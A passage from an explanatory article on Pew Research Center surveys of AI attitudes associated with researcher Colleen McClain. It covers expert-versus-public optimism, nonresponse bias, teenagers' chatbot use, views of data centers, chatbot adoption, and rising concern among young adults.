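(0.50 × 31 + 0.32 × 15 + 0.05 × 19 + 0.02 × 15) ÷ 0.89 ≈ 24%

We divide by 0.89 because these four groups make up 89% of the experts. Adjusting instead for the experts' gender mix raises the public's 17% only to about 20%. Both adjusted figures are still far below the experts' 56%. Education might explain more of the gap, but the report's demographic tables for the public don't include it.

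Nonresponse is harder to deal with. The public survey's cumulative response rate was lower, at 3%, but the expert survey has no weighting to offset the resulting error. Suppose that only 40% of the experts who didn't respond expected a positive effect. The figure for everyone on Pew's list would then be

0.12 × 56 + 0.88 × 40 ≈ 42%

That is 14 points below the published number, but still far above the public's 17%. The experts on the list would be no more optimistic than the public only if no more than about 12% of the nonrespondents expected a positive effect, which is hard to believe. So the gap is very probably real for this list of people, but its size is uncertain. Agreements within a few points, such as those on control and regulation, could easily result from who happened to reply.

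The direction of any bias is also unclear. An invitation that stresses the topic may attract enthusiasts, critics or both. Even without benchmarks for the whole field, Pew could have weighted the respondents to match its list, since it knew which conference each person on the list had attended. That would not have added the engineers who never publish, but it would have corrected for conferences whose participants were less likely to reply. Pew could also have checked for bias by comparing people who answered the first invitation with those who needed three reminders, using the kind of recruitment paradata that McClain had classified at Michigan.

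The two surveys took place at slightly different times, but this probably matters little. The share of the public more concerned than excited about AI had risen from 37% in 2021, but it moved only from 52% to 51% in the previous year and has stayed at about half since.

McClain and her co-authors do not judge which group is right, and the gap in optimism does not show which is. Experts know more about the technology, but they also have careers in it, and Yam acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that people who expected AI to do harm might not have stayed in the field. Experts in machine learning are also not necessarily authorities on employment or elections. Anderson similarly told Turner Lee that experts can't really speak to the experiences of people who know less about AI.

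The public and the experts could both be right on some questions. They can differ about whether AI will benefit them personally because a machine learning researcher may gain from it while a cashier loses a job to it. Whether AI's effect on the country is "positive" depends partly on how someone weighs benefits such as better medical care against lost jobs, and the question asks for a forecast over the 20 years to 2044.

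One of the widest gaps was over how often people currently interact with AI. Seventy-nine percent of experts thought that people in the US do so several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said they did. The experts were guessing about other people's use, and the adults could report only the AI they noticed. Someone who does not count a spam filter or a social media feed as AI could truthfully answer "less often" and still use it all day.

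## Surveys of teenagers, chatbots and data centers, 2025 and 2026

By February 2026, 36% of US adults told Pew they interact with AI at least several times a day, up from 27% in the survey Pew used for its 2025 comparison of the public with experts. Opinions of AI did not improve as use grew. McClain worked on five AI studies Pew published between June 2025 and August 2026. She led the one about teenagers, shared the byline with one colleague on two short reports, and was one of several authors on the other two.

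### ChatGPT use among adults

McClain and Olivia Sidoti published *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* on June 25, 2025. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,123 adults from February 24 to March 2 of that year. The share who had used ChatGPT had risen to 34%, from 23% in early 2024 and 18% in summer 2023. Among adults under 30, it had risen from 33% to 58% in two years, while only 10% of people 65 and older had used ChatGPT. The share of employed adults who used it for work had risen from 8% in March 2023 to 28%.

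The question was "Have you ever used ChatGPT?", so the figure includes people who tried the chatbot once and gave it up. It can therefore hardly fall, and it doesn't measure how many people kept using ChatGPT.

### Teenagers and their parents

For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each from September 25 to October 9, 2025. The margin of error was 3.3 points for both teenagers and parents.

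Pew reached the teenagers through their parents. The polling company Ipsos invited 3,516 members of its randomly recruited panel of adults who had earlier said they had a child of the right age. Parents confirmed this, answered questions, and decided whether Ipsos could contact the teenager. In families with several teenagers, Ipsos picked one at random. A parent and teenager were counted only if both finished the survey.

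Of the 2,067 eligible parents, 449 (22%) did not consent to contact with their child. Far fewer teenagers, 157, never started the survey or quit partway, and the researchers dropped three pairs who had skipped too many questions. Parents who refuse may be stricter about technology, and if their children use chatbots less than other teenagers, the survey overstates use. Weighting by traits such as race, region and income would not fully correct this. The cumulative response rate was 1.2%, lower than the 3% typical of Pew's own panel.

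| Activity | Teens who have used chatbots for it (%) | Parents who would be OK with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 57 | 79 |
| Help with schoolwork | 54 | 58 |
| Fun or entertainment | 47 | 69 |
| Summarizing an article, book or video | 42 | 64 |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 38 | 66 |
| Getting news | 19 | 50 |
| Casual conversation | 16 | 28 |
| Emotional support or advice | 12 | 18 |

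Twelve percent of all teenagers, and 18% of those who use chatbots, said they had ever used one for emotional support or advice. The question did not separate support from advice, or a single conversation from nightly use. 21% of Black teenagers, 13% of Hispanic teenagers and 8% of White teenagers said they had done so. Emotional support was the only use that a majority of parents (58%) were not OK with.

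Most teenagers who use chatbots for schoolwork don't rely on them heavily. Three percent of all teenagers said they did all or almost all of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 7% most of it, 21% some and 23% a little. Twenty percent of teenagers in households with incomes under $30,000 said they did at least most of their schoolwork this way, compared with 7% in households with incomes of at least $75,000. Fifty-nine percent of teenagers thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, but this is their impression of other students rather than a measured rate of cheating.

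Sixty-four percent of the teenagers said they use chatbots, while 51% of the parents said their teenager does. McClain and colleagues describe this as a gap between what parents perceive and what teenagers do. Much of the gap reflects parents' uncertainty, since 28% weren't sure and another 4% had never heard of chatbots. Only 18% said their teenager did not use them.

Because each teenager has a parent in the survey, the researchers could have counted how many parents were wrong about their own child. The report gives only the two totals. From these, the teenager used chatbots and the parent did not say so in at least 13% of pairs (64 − 51) and at most 49%. The share would be 49% if every parent who didn't answer "yes" had a teenager who used chatbots.

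When asked about the next 20 years, 36% of teenagers expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally and 15% expected a negative one, while 31% expected a positive effect on society and 26% a negative one. Among those who expected harm to society, 34% mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking or creativity, and 25% mentioned jobs.

### Data centers

McClain is the third of four authors on a short report about data centers, the buildings whose computers run AI and other online services. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses Pew's survey of 8,512 adults from January 20 to 26. It was Pew's first on the subject.

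Pew first asked how much people had heard about data centers, which it described as "buildings filled with computer equipment" that powers streaming, AI, online banking and other things. A quarter had heard a lot, half a little and a quarter nothing. Pew then asked only those who had heard of data centers whether they were "mostly good or bad" for five things. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026) gives the answers as percentages of those asked, while Pew's report uses percentages of all adults.

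| Effect on | Mostly bad, all adults (%) | Mostly bad, those who had heard of them (%) | Mostly good, all adults (%) | Mostly good, those who had heard of them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39 | 53 | 4 | 6 |
| Home energy costs | 38 | 50 | 6 | 8 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30 | 40 | 6 | 8 |
| Local jobs | 15 | 20 | 25 | 34 |
| Local tax revenue | 12 | 16 | 23 | 31 |

The same answers can therefore support a headline about a majority of those who had heard of data centers or one about four in ten Americans. Since 75% had heard of data centers, 53% of that group is about 40% of everyone surveyed, and the remaining one-point difference is due to rounding.

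People who had heard a lot about data centers were more negative about them than people who had heard a little. Two-thirds of those who had heard a lot thought data centers were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Learning about data centers may make people dislike them, but people who already dislike a project near their home also have more reason to read about it.

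Pew did not ask whether people would accept a data center near them, and results varied widely among polls that did. In a Gallup survey from early March, seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). In a Politico poll, 28% opposed a new data center in their area and 37% supported one, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. About a third of Politico's respondents took no side, while almost everyone in Gallup's survey did. Mentioning AI may also have lowered support. Support in Politico's poll fell to 23% when the question added a $5 increase in monthly energy bills, and to 12% when the increase was $50.

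### Chatbots and AI summaries

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23 for *Americans and AI 2026*, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. Pew lists all six authors as primary researchers, with McClain last. Forty-nine percent of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, and 24% used them daily. ChatGPT was the most used, at 44%, followed by Google's Gemini at 24%.

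Pew changed its question from "Have you ever used" a chatbot in 2024 to "Do you ever use" one in 2026. People who had tried a chatbot once and stopped would answer yes to the first question and probably no to the second, so real growth may have been larger than 16 points. Pew also asked everyone the 2026 question, including the 13% who had heard nothing about chatbots, but few of that 13% can have been users.

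More people read AI summaries at the top of search results (60%) than use chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one. Search engines show these summaries automatically, so AI use can spread among people who never chose it.

Forty percent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. For their own lives, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. These personal figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 result, when 43% thought AI was more likely to harm them than benefit them, because the 2024 question had no middle option. In 2026, 27% chose "equally positive and negative".

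Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and the most pessimistic about AI, with 14% expecting it to be good for society and 48% expecting it to be bad. So at least 52% of them (66 − 14) used chatbots without expecting AI to be good for society.

Using chatbots is consistent with worrying about AI. A chatbot can save one person an hour while AI in general puts other people out of work, and the survey asked about both. Among chatbot users, 61% said the tools help their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. Some people may also feel they have little choice about using them. Thirty-eight percent of employed adults use chatbots for work, and a worker who worries about being replaced has a reason to learn the tool. "AI" also covers more than chatbots, which were the first thing that came to mind for only 29% of adults. Another 8% thought of robots and science fiction.

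Teenagers gave much more hopeful answers than people slightly older than them:

| Expected effect of AI over 20 years | Ages 13–17, fall 2025 (%) | Ages 18–29, February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for them personally | 36 | 20 |
| Negative for them personally | 15 | 37 |
| Positive for society | 31 | 14 |
| Negative for society | 26 | 48 |

The questions were nearly identical, and the gaps are far larger than sampling error. Young adults may be more worried because they are looking for work or have just started working. The two surveys also used different panels about five months apart, and the teenagers all had parents who had joined a survey panel and agreed to let Ipsos contact them. These differences probably explain some of the contrast but seem unlikely to explain most of it.

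The report also gives some support to an earlier suspicion that the 2024 figures on confidence in government regulation of AI depended on who was president. After Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The overall share rose only from 62% to 67%.

### Rising concern among young adults

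McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (August 2026) reported on a Pew survey of 3,488 adults conducted from June 22 to 28. Asked how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, 52% said more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% said equally concerned and excited. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points.

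| % more concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The 2021 question was worded differently from the current one, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after explaining what they do, as Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reported that young adults' concern had risen 24 points since 2021, a comparison across the two wordings. The change in wording doesn't explain the rise, because concern has risen 26 points since December 2022, when the question was already worded as it is now.

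Nearly all of the national increase in concern came between December 2022 and summer 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's release. The national figure has barely changed since then, but concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park emphasize the rise among young adults and do not discuss the decline.

The margin of error for adults under 30 was 4.3 points in Pew's February survey and probably about 5 in the June survey, which had fewer respondents. The 8-point rise from 2025 is therefore only slightly larger than chance might produce, while the 16-point rise from 2024 is much too large to be due to chance. A majority of all young adults are probably now more concerned than excited.

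Jobs may be part of the reason. Seventy-one percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and among adults under 30 the share rose from 61% to 73%. Other polls disagree about whether younger people are more pessimistic. Younger people were somewhat less likely to expect job losses in a May survey by CBS News and YouGov, but Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Gen Z the most pessimistic about job losses.

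### Comparison with other pollsters

In its February survey Pew asked about the pace at which AI was "advancing." Sixty-three percent said it was too quick, 2% too slow and 19% about right, and 16% weren't sure. YouGov (2026) found that 71% said "too fast" in early May. When it asked a similar question about three weeks later, the share ranged from 59% of independents to 71% of Democrats.

Removing the middle option has a larger effect. In late 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, but some of them might have chosen Pew's middle option, that the current pace was about right.

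Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to attract agreement, because some respondents agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports an Ipsos poll in which 63% agreed that AI products and services made them nervous. That is 11 points above Pew's latest figure for people more concerned than excited, but people who are equally nervous and excited could also agree with the Ipsos statement.

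Measures of use also depend on wording. In a November 2025 poll in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 38% of adults said they never used AI for personal activities. Three months later, 51% told Pew they did not use chatbots. Use almost certainly did not fall between the two polls, since NORC asked about AI in general, which can include a voice assistant or a search summary.

Like Pew, Quinnipiac University found more concern than excitement about AI in a poll released in March 2026. Pew's general questions all drew more negative than positive answers, by 8 points on AI's effect on people's own lives, 24 on its effect on society, and 43 on whether people were more concerned or more excited. These results support the claim that Americans lean negative on AI, but any single percentage is hard to interpret without the question that produced it.

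### Position in late 2026

Pew Research Center's staff page still listed McClain as a senior researcher in late October 2026. Her other recent work covers subjects in her FOSI profile, especially children's use of technology and social media. In a survey about children's screen time, 58% of parents said they were doing the best they could, and about four in ten said they could do better. Another study found that nearly four in ten adults belong to an online community, such as a Facebook group or Reddit forum. The latest study on Pew's list found that roughly a quarter of Americans have friends they met online.
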